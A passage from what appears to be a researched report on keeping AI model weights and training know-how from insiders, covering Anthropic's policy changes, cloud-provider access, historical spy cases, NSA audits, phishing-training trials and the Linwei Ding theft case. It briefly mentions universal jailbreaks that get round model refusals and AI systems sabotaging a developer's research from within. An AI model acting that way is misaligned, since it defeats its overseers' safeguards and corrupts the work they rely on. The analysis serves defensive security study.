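In May 2025, the same month it activated these controls, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers it promised to protect against. The ASL-3 security standard, part of the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning the most capable employees working under a government's influence. A revision on 14 May excluded all sophisticated insiders, along with any insiders whom a state had compromised.

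In a footnote, Anthropic defines basic and sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process model weights, not by their skill. A sophisticated insider has standing access or "can request time-limited access", while a basic insider has neither standing nor temporary access. An unskilled junior engineer who can ask a colleague for two hours on the right server therefore counts as sophisticated, and a skilled hacker in the finance department without such access counts as basic.

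The excluded class is the restricted group itself, at least for weights. Under just-in-time access, hardly anyone has a standing permission, so a definition that mentioned only standing permissions would have excluded almost nobody. Because the definition also mentions requesting access, it covers everyone whose job could lead them to the weights.

Under the standard, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights from outsiders and from the rest of its staff, but not to preventing theft by members of the restricted group. A hospital told that "only a small group can reach the weights" might take the group's small size as assurance about the people in it, which the standard doesn't give. Employees who know the training recipe but can't reach the weights count as basic insiders, but the standard doesn't cover theft of the recipe, only theft of the weights.

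Anthropic still has defences against the group that its standard excludes. A member needs a colleague's approval and has to get terabytes past the limit on outgoing data. But a member with a genuine reason will get that approval and can then misuse the access. Anthropic does not claim that these defences are enough.

Anthropic has given two different explanations. In the policy's change log, it argues that the protection was unnecessary. Its main fear at this level was that a model would help people make chemical or biological weapons, most likely through many people using it without safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets round a model's refusals, was a likelier route to that than theft, and that the "relatively small number of employees" able to steal the model did not change the risk much. A second danger on the list, AI systems sabotaging the company's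 research from within, did not depend on theft.

That reasoning is coherent for the harm it considers, but it may be too quick, because one employee who posted the weights online would give a great many people an unguarded model. It also doesn't cover commercial theft or what a customer might lose. In February 2026 Anthropic gave a plainer reason, that defending against sophisticated insiders and the strongest state attackers takes "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons could be true, but a buyer can learn much about the company's defences only from the second.

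Anthropic called the May 2025 change, a single footnote, a minor revision. But its policy required it to restrict deployment if it could not show that it met the standard. Under the old wording, the evidence would have had to cover employees with access to the weights, unless they were highly sophisticated agents of a state. The change removed those employees from the test, and Anthropic declared the same month that it had met the standard.

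### Staff at the cloud companies

Anthropic also keeps its model weights on other companies' computers. Customers can use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which develop AI models themselves. Critics argued that this breached Anthropic's policy. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic promised to resist corporate espionage teams, and that Google, Microsoft and Amazon could have such teams too. The worry is that a cloud company's staff, who control the buildings and machines, might be able to reach weights that a rival's hackers could not.

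Anthropic replied that this threat was out of scope and that the May 2025 revision had made that clear. The critics disagreed. The revision concerns insiders, and its footnote depends on the words "internal employees". The policy covers partners under a separate heading, where Anthropic promised to document how its models would meet the criteria even in another company's environment with different safeguards.

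The critics have the stronger argument about the wording. The reason given in the change log for the exclusion is the small number of employees who might be able to steal a model, and it would be odd to count a Google technician among those employees. It is harder to say whether Anthropic broke its promise. It had promised to be highly protected against most attackers, not all of them, and to show a breach the critics would need to know what a cloud technician can really do. Cloud companies design their systems to keep their own operators away from customers' data, and they would lose an enormous business if they were caught stealing it.

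The dispute shows customers that a developer's list of authorised employees may leave out people who could conceivably reach a model's weights. If the hospital uses a model through a cloud service, those people include some who are employed, vetted and managed by another company. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the document on the security blog rud.is, Anthropic now lists the spread of its computing across providers of "uneven security maturity" among the reasons that weights are getting harder to protect.

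### Anthropic's policy since 2025

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has amended it several times since, with version 3.4 taking effect on 8 July. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer sets a fixed list of controls for each future level, an approach Anthropic had found too rigid, but it commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot follow alone while competitors do not.

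The strictest recommendation applies once AI can replace a company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic argues that by then even malicious employees with the highest level of access should not be able to cause a catastrophe. Strong internal compartments, controls and monitoring would probably have to apply to everyone, including the chief executive. This reverses the 2025 exclusion, but only as advice to the industry. Anthropic's own plans at the same threshold include keeping centralised logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by staff.

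A change in version 3.4 created a restricted group that outsiders can see. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports with some passages removed. Previously, all employees with regular clearance were to receive the complete text. Now at least 200 must receive it, and the rest get a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic says it made the change because some information matters to its assessment of risk but is sensitive enough to need "greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company grows. The phrase "regular clearance" shows that staff have different clearances, as the 2024 plan proposed. The figure of 200 is a minimum for one document, not a count of the people who know how Claude is trained.

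Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes weight security among the measures meant to prevent harm. According to rud.is, Anthropic's security still isn't designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown ways to break in, and Anthropic's position is that no leading AI developer can currently defend against them. Anthropic also expects stealing weights to become more attractive as developers close other routes, such as training a copy on a model's answers.

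The August report lists ten controls, including approval by a second person. Anthropic has removed the caveats on six of them from the public version, and readers can't tell which six. The company has a fair reason to hide weaknesses from attackers. But although customers can confirm that a second person has to approve requests for the weights, they can't tell whether some employees or systems are exempt.

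Know-how seems to have received attention later than model weights did. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next major model from November to January while it improved safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company plans to protect its algorithmic secrets by moving more of its research into environments like the isolated clusters it already uses for its most sensitive models. So some of that research is presumably still outside such environments, with weaker protection than the weights have.

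The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and reported finding and fixing over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A six-week pause costs money when the leading companies are a few months apart, so it is better evidence of seriousness than a policy document, though, as with OpenAI's engineers, it is evidence only of effort.

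Almost everything known about Anthropic's controls comes from Anthropic, whereas much of what is known about OpenAI's comes from people who were worried about those controls. That difference alone could make Anthropic look better. Anthropic's daily practice may be less tidy than its documents. In October 2026, according to the NDTV article, a security start-up said it had broken into Slack channels where Anthropic employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned business contacts and basic user account records among the data taken. If the start-up is right, some of Anthropic's know-how was in a chat system, as it was at OpenAI, and the controls on the weights did not protect it.

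### What other developers publish

Other large developers also publish safety frameworks, and some laws now require them to. This comparison uses versions from 2024 and 2025, which the companies may have changed since, as Anthropic has.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included a security level at which nobody outside the core research team could access a model's raw weights without someone else's agreement, except for a stated business reason. At a higher level, staff could access the weights only from specially hardened workstations. In its 2025 revision, Google instead tied its recommendations to RAND's levels for protecting weights.

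Meta's February 2025 framework limited access to a model according to how dangerous it was. If testing showed a high risk, Meta would not release the model and only a core research team would have access. If the risk was critical, development would stop and only a small number of experts would have access. A valuable training method for a harmless model would not trigger these restrictions.

Amazon's framework from the same month was more specific about everyday access. To work with model systems or data, engineers and data scientists had to belong to designated permission groups and log in from company-managed computers using hardware tokens. Microsoft's framework listed insider threats among the dangers it would protect high-risk models from, which on paper goes further than Anthropic's standard. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claimed its security was sufficient to stop a motivated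 attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. That wording could cover know-how as well as weights, but it doesn't specify who has access.

These documents differ more in subject than in strictness. Google and Meta were mainly concerned that a stolen or misused model could do serious harm, so they tied the tightest limits to a model's capabilities. Restricting know-how protects a company's lead over its rivals, so there is little reason to cover it in a framework written to prevent catastrophes. A company could follow such a framework fully and still give every researcher access to all of its know-how.

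## The argument for a small group, premise by premise

A company that limits its know-how to a few researchers must think the limit is worth the trouble. The usual case for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The fewer people have access to a secret, the fewer chances there are of a compromise, in which a member leaks the secret, deliberately or by mistake, or an attacker takes over a member's account.
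2. Compartments limit how much one compromise reveals.
3. A short list of members makes a leak easier to trace, which should also discourage people from leaking.
4. Restricting access therefore lowers the expected loss, which is the chance of a compromise multiplied by the damage it would do.

Each premise is true to some extent. How far it holds depends mainly on who is attacking and whether the secret is in a file or in someone's head.

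### Fewer people, fewer chances

As a general rule, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the risk of theft or leakage rises with the number of employees and contractors who work with an insight. They put no numbers on it, but a simple model gives a feel for the size of the effect. Suppose that each member has the same chance, p, of a compromise in a given year, and that one member's compromise makes no difference to anyone else's chance. One member gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all n members do with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore:

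1 − (1 − p)^n

The values of p in the table, and all the probabilities calculated from them, are illustrations. Outsiders don't know the real rate, and the companies may not either.

| Members | Chance of a compromise if p is 0.1% | Chance of a compromise if p is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 64% |
| 200 | 18% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 86.5% | over 99.9% |

If each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a compromise, a company with 2,000 people on its access list will probably have one. Cutting the list to 50 makes a compromise unlikely, but at 1,000 it is still more likely than not. For small groups, the risk is close to the number of people times the chance per person, so halving the group roughly halves the risk.

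A restricted group also gives attackers fewer people to study. An intelligence service that could learn little about each of 2,000 employees can look closely at 50, find out who has debts or a grudge, and write each of them a convincing email. If this raises p from 0.1 to 2 percent, the chance of a compromise among the 50 is 64 percent, compared with 86.5 percent for the larger group, and the small group loses most of its advantage. It loses all of it when p reaches about 3.9 percent, 39 times its original value. That could happen if the attacker had a fixed budget and each person's risk rose in proportion to the money spent on them, since the attacker could spend forty times as much on each of the 50.

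The concern that attackers will concentrate on the few people with access is probably overstated, because the company can concentrate its effort too. A security team that could never closely monitor 2,000 accounts may manage it for 50. Careless leaks also don't depend on an attacker's budget, and a researcher who talks too freely at parties won't talk more because fewer people have access. So a small group should protect a secret best against carelessness and opportunistic thieves, and least against a patient state.

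The model covers a single year. Over five years, the same 50 people have a 22 percent chance of at least one compromise. For know-how, n also has to include everyone who has ever learned the secret, because former members still remember it after the company closes their accounts. If ten members leave and are replaced each year, then after five years the group still has 50 members, but 100 people know the secret. This raises the annual chance of a compromise from 4.9 to about 9.5 percent, even if former members are no riskier than current ones.

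Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give their owner an advantage for only a few weeks, while others may stay valuable for years. When the advantage is that brief, the company can more or less ignore people who left last year.

### What compartments change

Dividing staff into compartments does not reduce the chance that somebody leaks. If each person has a 0.1 percent chance of being compromised in a year, 200 people have an 18 percent chance of at least one compromise, whether they form one group or four groups of 50.

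Compartments do reduce how much a thief gets. If all 200 people know everything, one compromise can reveal the whole secret. If each group of 50 knows only its own quarter, each quarter has a 4.9 percent chance of leaking in a year, and the chance that all four leak in the same year is 0.049 to the fourth power, or about 6 in a million. The expected loss falls as well. If the quarters are equally valuable, it drops from 18 percent of the secret's value to 4.9 percent, the same as if only 50 people knew the secret. The best argument for compartments is that the company gets this lower expected loss while keeping all 200 people at work.

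A real secret may not divide into equally valuable parts. One compartment might hold the key idea while the other three hold routine engineering, so the expected loss would depend almost entirely on the people in that one compartment. Or a quarter of the secret may be nearly useless without the rest, and the company would lose less than the model predicts.

The figure of 6 in a million also depends on the leaks being independent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that an attacker's costs grow with the number of compartments, because each one needs its own operation. This is true only if the compartments share nothing important, and in most companies they share a good deal.

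Suppose one manager reads the work of all four groups and has the same 0.1 percent chance of being compromised as everyone else. The chance that all four quarters leak then rises to about one in a thousand, roughly 175 times higher. The manager may well be a senior executive, whom attackers have more reason to target.

A shared computer system has the same effect. If all four groups keep their files on one server, and there is a 1 percent chance that somebody breaks into it during the year, the chance of losing everything is at least 1 percent, however carefully the company has drawn up the four lists. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore want companies at ISL4 to remove shared databases, file systems and services from the most sensitive compartments as far as possible.

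The same adversary may also target all the groups. Suppose that in one year out of a hundred, a foreign intelligence service runs a recruiting campaign across the whole company and raises every member's p to 2 percent. That year, each group has a 64 percent chance of leaking, and there is about a 16 percent chance that all four leak. Averaged over all years, the chance of losing everything is about one in 600. The figure calculated by assuming independence is nearly 300 times too low, even though the groups in this example have separate managers and servers.

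A one in 600 chance of losing everything is still far better than the 18 percent chance without compartments. A company that divides its secrets gains a lot, but should expect to gain much less than the multiplication implies.

### When two people must agree

Under two-person authorisation, one compromised member is not enough to open a file, and the thief needs at least two. With 50 members and p at 0.1 percent, the chance that at least two fall in the same year is:

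1 − 0.999^50 − 50 × 0.001 × 0.999^49 ≈ 0.12%

The formula subtracts the chance of no compromises and the chance of exactly one, which is the last term. The risk to the file falls from 4.9 percent to 0.12 percent. A company would have to cut the group to one or two people to reduce the risk as much, which is not plausible.

The improvement is large because p is small. If attackers concentrate on the group and p rises to 2 percent, a second approval lowers the risk only from 64 to 26 percent.

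The calculation also assumes that an honest colleague always refuses a dishonest request. In practice a thief will disguise the request as ordinary work. If honest colleagues approve one such request in ten, the risk rises from 0.12 percent to about 0.6 percent. But two compromised members may be working for different people or may not know about each other, which would make them less likely to help each other than the model assumes.

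None of this applies to what a member remembers, so the chance that one of the 50 passes on know-how is still 4.9 percent.

### Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the obvious historical test of the argument. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, believed in compartmentalising information. According to the Nuclear Museum, most workers learned only what their jobs required and could discuss their work only with designated supervisors.

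Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, had looser rules inside its fence. Its director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted scientists to be able to talk to one another. *Documents from Restricted Data*, by the historian Wellerstein, describes a memo in which Oppenheimer looked for a middle way between the free exchange scientists preferred and Groves's rules. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* sets out the resulting policy, which gave written material to anyone who could work more effectively with it and left conversation unregulated. The library kept a list of who could see which secret documents. Groves complained about the weekly colloquium, and he and Oppenheimer eventually agreed to admit scientists but not technicians.

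Los Alamos therefore had strict barriers to entry and fairly loose ones between the people inside. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, was past nearly all of them. He had begun passing British atomic research to the Soviet Union after Germany invaded it in 1941, and in 1943 he went to America with a team of British scientists. Groves had insisted that the British clear their own people, but MI5, Britain's security service, had one day to review Fuchs's case, according to the Nuclear Museum.

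Stricter need-to-know rules would not have kept Fuchs out, because he needed the information for his work. He was one of the main contributors to the implosion bomb, and nobody understood it better, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory. In the confession reproduced in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he says that he at first gave the Russians mainly the product of his own work, which compartments could not have kept from him. He considered the principle of the plutonium bomb's design the worst thing he had given away. Tighter compartments might still have limited how much he learned from colleagues.

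Compartments contained people at the edges of the project better than those whose work joined its parts together. Oscar Seborer, an army technician who also spied at Los Alamos, had only a limited view of the project, and the laboratory's historians consider Fuchs by far the most damaging spy there. Fuchs also carried knowledge from one compartment into another, since he had worked on uranium enrichment before going to Los Alamos in August 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would require a formal review, and perhaps a cooling-off period, before such a transfer. That would stop someone from using two sets of permissions at once, but they would still remember what they had learned in the first role.

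Historians now know of four spies at wartime Los Alamos. One of them, Theodore Hall, was a Harvard graduate who approached Soviet intelligence in November 1944. Neither he nor Fuchs knew about the other, but their leaks were not independent in the sense that the model requires. Both were committed communists who volunteered, as the Department of Energy notes, so their shared belief made both leaks more likely. A company that hires most of its researchers from the same few circles could have a similar problem if many people in those circles believed, for instance, that a technique ought to be public, and this made several of them willing to leak it.

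Hall, the second spy, was also useful to the Soviets because his information supplemented and confirmed what Fuchs had sent. The formula counts only the first leak, but a buyer has reason to doubt a stolen recipe from one source, and a second copy can settle the doubt. A second copy could also expose a canary trap, because a thief can compare the two and see where they differ.

The strongest historical evidence against the argument concerns tracing leaks. Manhattan Project officials opened more than 1,500 investigations into leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Security staff listened to telephone calls and read the mail, but they caught no spies at Los Alamos, as Wellerstein notes in *Why spy?* (2015). Fuchs went on spying after the war at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, where MI5 reviewed his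 record again and found nothing incriminating.

Fuchs's exposure in 1949 came from outside the project. American codebreakers in the VENONA programme had deciphered Soviet messages that reported meetings with a source in the Manhattan Project. The short list then helped investigators, who, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, narrowed the suspects to two people, Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls, another German-born physicist. By then Fuchs had been passing secrets for more than seven years.

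Even after identifying a spy, the authorities could struggle to prove the case. The government would not reveal in court that it could read Soviet messages. MI5 tapped Fuchs's telephone and opened his post for months but found nothing, and he was convicted because he confessed. Hall admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in the early 1950s, and the authorities dropped the matter. The public learned about Seborer only in 2019, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory.

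So a short list helps investigators once they know that a secret has leaked. It is much less useful for detecting a leak, because copying a recipe leaves the original in place. The AI company may first suspect a leak when a rival's model improves, which has several innocent explanations. A short list also deters people who fear being caught, but the risk did not stop Fuchs, who acted out of conviction.

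The Manhattan Project is a biased sample, since people study its security because of the spies who beat it. Nobody can count the workers in other parts of the project who might have sold valuable secrets if they had known any. Groves's compartments may have prevented many leaks, but prevented leaks would not appear in the records.

### The NSA after Snowden

Fuchs stole mainly what he understood, whereas Edward Snowden took files. Snowden was a contractor and system administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, and in 2013 he gave journalists documents about its surveillance programmes. Government auditors later estimated that he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. Nobody could memorise that much, so controls on files ought to have worked well.

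Administrators can often open restricted files too, which makes n harder to count. If a company lets 50 researchers see a recipe, and 20 administrators can get into the server that holds it, 70 people can reach the file. With p at 0.1 percent, the chance of a compromise is 6.8 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for the researchers alone.

Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, also thought too many people had access, including at least 1,000 system administrators, according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013). He planned to replace 90 percent of them with automated systems, and The World (2013) reported his reasoning that limiting the number of people with access would prevent leaks. In the model, a cut from 1,000 people to 100 lowers the annual chance of a compromise from 63 percent to 9.5 percent, which greatly reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. The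 security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with the approach. He wrote in *Protecting Against Leakers* that the best defence is to limit the number of trusted people an organisation needs, but added that Alexander was doing it too late.

The agency also brought in a two-person rule. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter said, in remarks reported by Fox News, that administrators with access to sensitive, compartmented intelligence would have to work with a colleague.

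Three years later, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the 40 measures that the NSA had begun after the leak. The auditors chose measures that dealt with privileged access, meaning more power over a system than an ordinary user has.

The agency had fully carried out two of the seven. It had divided administrators into tiers according to their tasks, and it had counted them and withdrawn powers from those who didn't need them. Two more were partly in place, including the two-person rule for data centres and machine rooms. At three of the four sites they visited, the auditors found server racks and sensitive equipment unlocked. Two people had to enter the room together, but either could then have opened a rack alone.

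The remaining three had not worked, and two of these were attempts to make a group smaller. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that before the leak, the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. Officials said they had tracked them in a manually kept spreadsheet that they no longer had. In the summer of 2013, the agency revoked some users' privileges and told them to reapply with a justification. It reported the reduction as complete that July, but the number of privileged users then rose steadily.

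Something similar happened with the staff who may move data on removable drives. The list of their names had become corrupted in the months before the leak. The agency asked everyone who wanted the permission to request it. It received fewer requests than its earlier estimate of how many people had the permission, and declared a reduction. Officials admitted they could not support the estimate. Over the following year, the number of people with the permission grew.

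The NSA objected that the auditors had understated its progress. It said that its mission changed from day to day and that no single measure could remove the risk from insiders. The auditors agreed that nobody could eliminate the risk and that the agency had reduced some of it. This seems fair to both sides, since a tiered system with fewer unnecessary powers is an improvement even if the total keeps growing.

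The audit is better evidence of how hard it is to shrink a group and keep it small than of whether smaller groups leak less, because this group grew. The agency had just suffered one of the largest leaks in its history and its director wanted fewer people with access, but the number of privileged users rose anyway because people kept needing permissions to do their jobs. An AI company that hires quickly and starts new projects every month will feel the same pressure, probably with less reason to resist it. The audit doesn't settle whether Alexander's 90 percent cut took place, since privileged users are a broader category than administrators and the published version blacks out the numbers.

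Doubts remained in 2017, when the Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* recommended that the NSA's director check whether the measures the agency had reported as complete were enough to meet their goals.

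## Trained and vetted staff: what screening and training can catch

The main argument for a small group is that fewer people are in a position to leak. A vendor that tells the hospital its staff are "trained and approved" is also claiming that each of them is less likely than an ordinary employee to leak anything. If true, this is valuable, because in a small group, halving each member's risk of leaking reduces the total risk about as much as halving the group, without depriving half the researchers of information they need.

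### Which insider each measure addresses

Security training teaches staff about common attacks such as phishing, in which an attacker's email tricks the reader into clicking a link or typing in a password. Compartment training teaches new members of a compartment what it contains, which colleagues belong to it and whom to ask before sending anything out. Both mainly help careless insiders, who would follow the rules if they knew them or remembered them in time. Neither stops a researcher who wants to sell secrets, and a thief may even learn from compartment training which documents are worth most.

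Screening takes place before a company hires someone or admits them to a restricted group. The company confirms the person's identity, past jobs and qualifications, and may also look at criminal records, debts and outside business interests. This can catch an applicant with an invented career or a history of theft. It also makes it harder for an intelligence service to place its own candidate, who will need a background that passes these checks.

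Screening can't predict a grievance that begins two years after the check or a later threat against a relative. A company can repeat the check, and RAND's stricter security levels require staff to disclose risky relationships, which gives a coerced employee a chance to ask for help.

Behaviour monitoring compares what people do on company systems with what they or their colleagues normally do. It might flag an engineer who suddenly opens hundreds of another team's files. It can catch a malicious or coerced insider who passed screening, or an outsider using a stolen account. It is therefore especially important for people with access to the weights, whom Anthropic's security standard excludes. It can't detect anything that happens away from company systems, such as a conversation over dinner.

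Monitoring also raises false alarms, which are easier to handle in a small group. Suppose a company of 5,000 people employs two thieves, and each year its software flags 90 percent of thieves and 1 percent of honest staff. It will flag about 50 honest people and one or two thieves, and investigators will have to work out who the thieves are. In a restricted group of 50, the same software would flag an honest member about once every two years. A security team could investigate that alarm properly, and could make the software much more sensitive and still have time to investigate the extra alarms. The rates are invented, but the same problem arises whenever thieves are rare.

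When employees leave, the company closes their accounts, collects their devices and reminds them of the agreements they signed. It should also review what they downloaded in their last few months, because someone about to join a rival has a reason to take files and can still access them until the last day.

### What trials of training have found

Training is the easiest of these measures to test, because an organisation can send its own staff fake phishing emails and count the clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial at UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system, in which 19,789 employees received a fake email about once a month for eight months in 2023.

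The hospital system had assigned everyone at random to one of five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page. The page was either a fixed text or an interactive exercise, and its advice was either general or about the email the person had just fallen for. The fifth group, the control, saw only an error message.

Training helped a little, lowering the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points compared with the control group, or about 9.5 percent in relative terms. The choice of email made far more difference, as these click rates show.

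| Subject of the fake email | Control group | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

About 10 percent of employees clicked a phishing link in the first month. By the end of the eighth month, 56 percent had clicked at least once, so a patient attacker would have fooled most of the staff.

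Ho and colleagues also examined the annual security course that every employee had to take. People who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as people who had last taken it more than a year before. This doesn't quite prove that the course was useless, because everyone compared had taken it at least once, so a permanent benefit would produce the same pattern. A permanent benefit is unlikely, though, because earlier studies found that people's gains on security quizzes disappear within months.

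One reason for the weak results is that people ignored the training pages. More than half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Those who completed an interactive exercise were 19 percent less likely to click later. The exercise may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely to finish exercises. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because people who finished the fixed pages did no better afterwards. That is some evidence for it, but an interactive exercise takes more effort to finish, so the people who finish one may be more careful than those who finish a fixed page.

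A later trial, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), dealt with this problem by making staff do the training first. It covered 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm between December 2024 and April 2025. One group watched lecture videos and took a quiz, a second did the same and then practised on sample emails, and a control group had no training until the trial was over. Within three months, each person received one of nineteen fake emails.

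Neither kind of training had a statistically significant effect on how many people clicked (p = 0.450) or how many reported the email (p = 0.417). The click rate rose from 7 percent for easy emails to 15 percent for hard ones. The control group was small because regulations required the firm to train most of its staff, so the trial could have missed an improvement as small as the one in San Diego, but its results make a large improvement unlikely.

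Rozema and Davis also found that in 36 to 55 percent of cases, depending on the group, somebody reported a fake email before anyone else clicked it. A security team that acts on the first report can protect everyone else, so a quick way to report suspicious messages may help more than another hour of training videos.

Training can even appear to do harm. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of about 14,000 employees at one company, half of the people who clicked on a phishing email saw a training page. In that half, 801 people went on to click on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the untrained half. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain and Jost, 2024) found that training did help, but mainly by reminding people that the threat exists, and few people read the content. Lain and Jost describe phishing as a problem of attention rather than knowledge.

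Slightly lowering each person's chance of clicking a phishing email does little to protect a group of 50. Suppose an attacker sends one email to each member, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5 percent. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3 percent, the group's chance falls only to 98.7 percent. Cutting the group to five untrained people would lower it to 41 percent.

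If members of the restricted group need a hardware security key to log in, as at Anthropic, a stolen password is of little use, however many people fall for a phishing email. The hospital would learn more by asking a vendor whether everyone in the group uses such a key than by asking how many completed the annual training course.

### From emails to conversations

Phishing trials measure one quick decision about one kind of message. A member of a restricted group also has to avoid revealing secrets at conferences, in job interviews and to friends at other companies. There seems to be no trial of similar size on whether training helps with that, and one would be difficult to run because a company can't count disclosures in conversation the way it counts clicks.

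Training might prevent leaks in conversation better than it prevents phishing. Most people already know not to click on suspicious links, but a new researcher may not know that a failed experiment is secret, or that a colleague at lunch is outside the compartment. A short briefing can teach them this. It can also be given in person and cover the researcher's own work, unlike a web page that people close within seconds.

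There are also reasons to expect training to work less well here than against phishing. People usually make indiscreet remarks in the middle of an interesting discussion, when they are thinking about the subject and not the rules. Like phishing, this is a problem of attention, but it is harder because the question may come from a friend and contains no odd-looking link. There is also no software to filter the conversation beforehand or hardware key to limit the damage afterwards.

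The results of phishing studies probably apply in part to protecting AI development secrets. A company should explain clearly, once, what is secret and who may hear it, and then give short reminders at risky moments, such as the week before a conference. This advice is inferred from the phishing studies, so a company that wanted direct evidence could hire people to pose as recruiters and see what its staff tell them. The test would be intrusive, and staff would resent it, but it would be better evidence than a course completion rate.

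### Linwei Ding's nineteen months

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The material described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges concerned know-how about the machines that train models, not model weights.

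He copied text into Apple Notes, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Google did not learn of any uploads until December 2023, about nineteen months after the first.

Meanwhile, Ding had discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and founded another, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. They also said an intern used his badge to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

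Ding allegedly told an internal investigator that he had uploaded the files as a record of his work and had no plans to leave. Soon after, he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google then learned that he had presented his company at an investor conference, and the FBI obtained warrants to search his home and cloud account.

Monitoring was the control that failed, and Google took nineteen months to notice the theft. It could have blocked uploads to personal cloud accounts, as RAND's framework suggests for restricted files. Labels that follow copied text into new documents might have caught the PDFs. Comparing the engineer's badge records with his network connections might have shown that he was not in the building. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and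 feeble" in an order. At sentencing, Chhabria called it a "systematic, brazen effort".

A smaller group would probably have reduced the loss without preventing it. The defence argued that a wide range of Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, as Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports. The jury did not accept this as an excuse, but it may well have been true. Ding built data-centre software, so even a short access list for that software would have included him. Separate compartments could have kept him away from the chip designs and the network card, if his work didn't require them.

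Training might have made a difference to the intern with the badge, but it would not have stopped Ding, who disguised his files and so presumably knew he was breaking the rules. Teaching staff to refuse and report odd requests can help against a thief even if the thief ignores the training. Screening Ding at hiring would have found little, since the evidence of his outside ventures dates from 2022. Repeated checks, or a rule requiring employees to declare other jobs, might have revealed more, although he could have lied.

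In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, ruling that the evidence did not show Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, but the trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, and he is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

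The recommended sentence had been between zero and six months. Someone who expects to build a valuable company from stolen designs may accept the risk of a year in prison, so the threat of prosecution protects a company less than one might hope.

### The recorder at OpenAI

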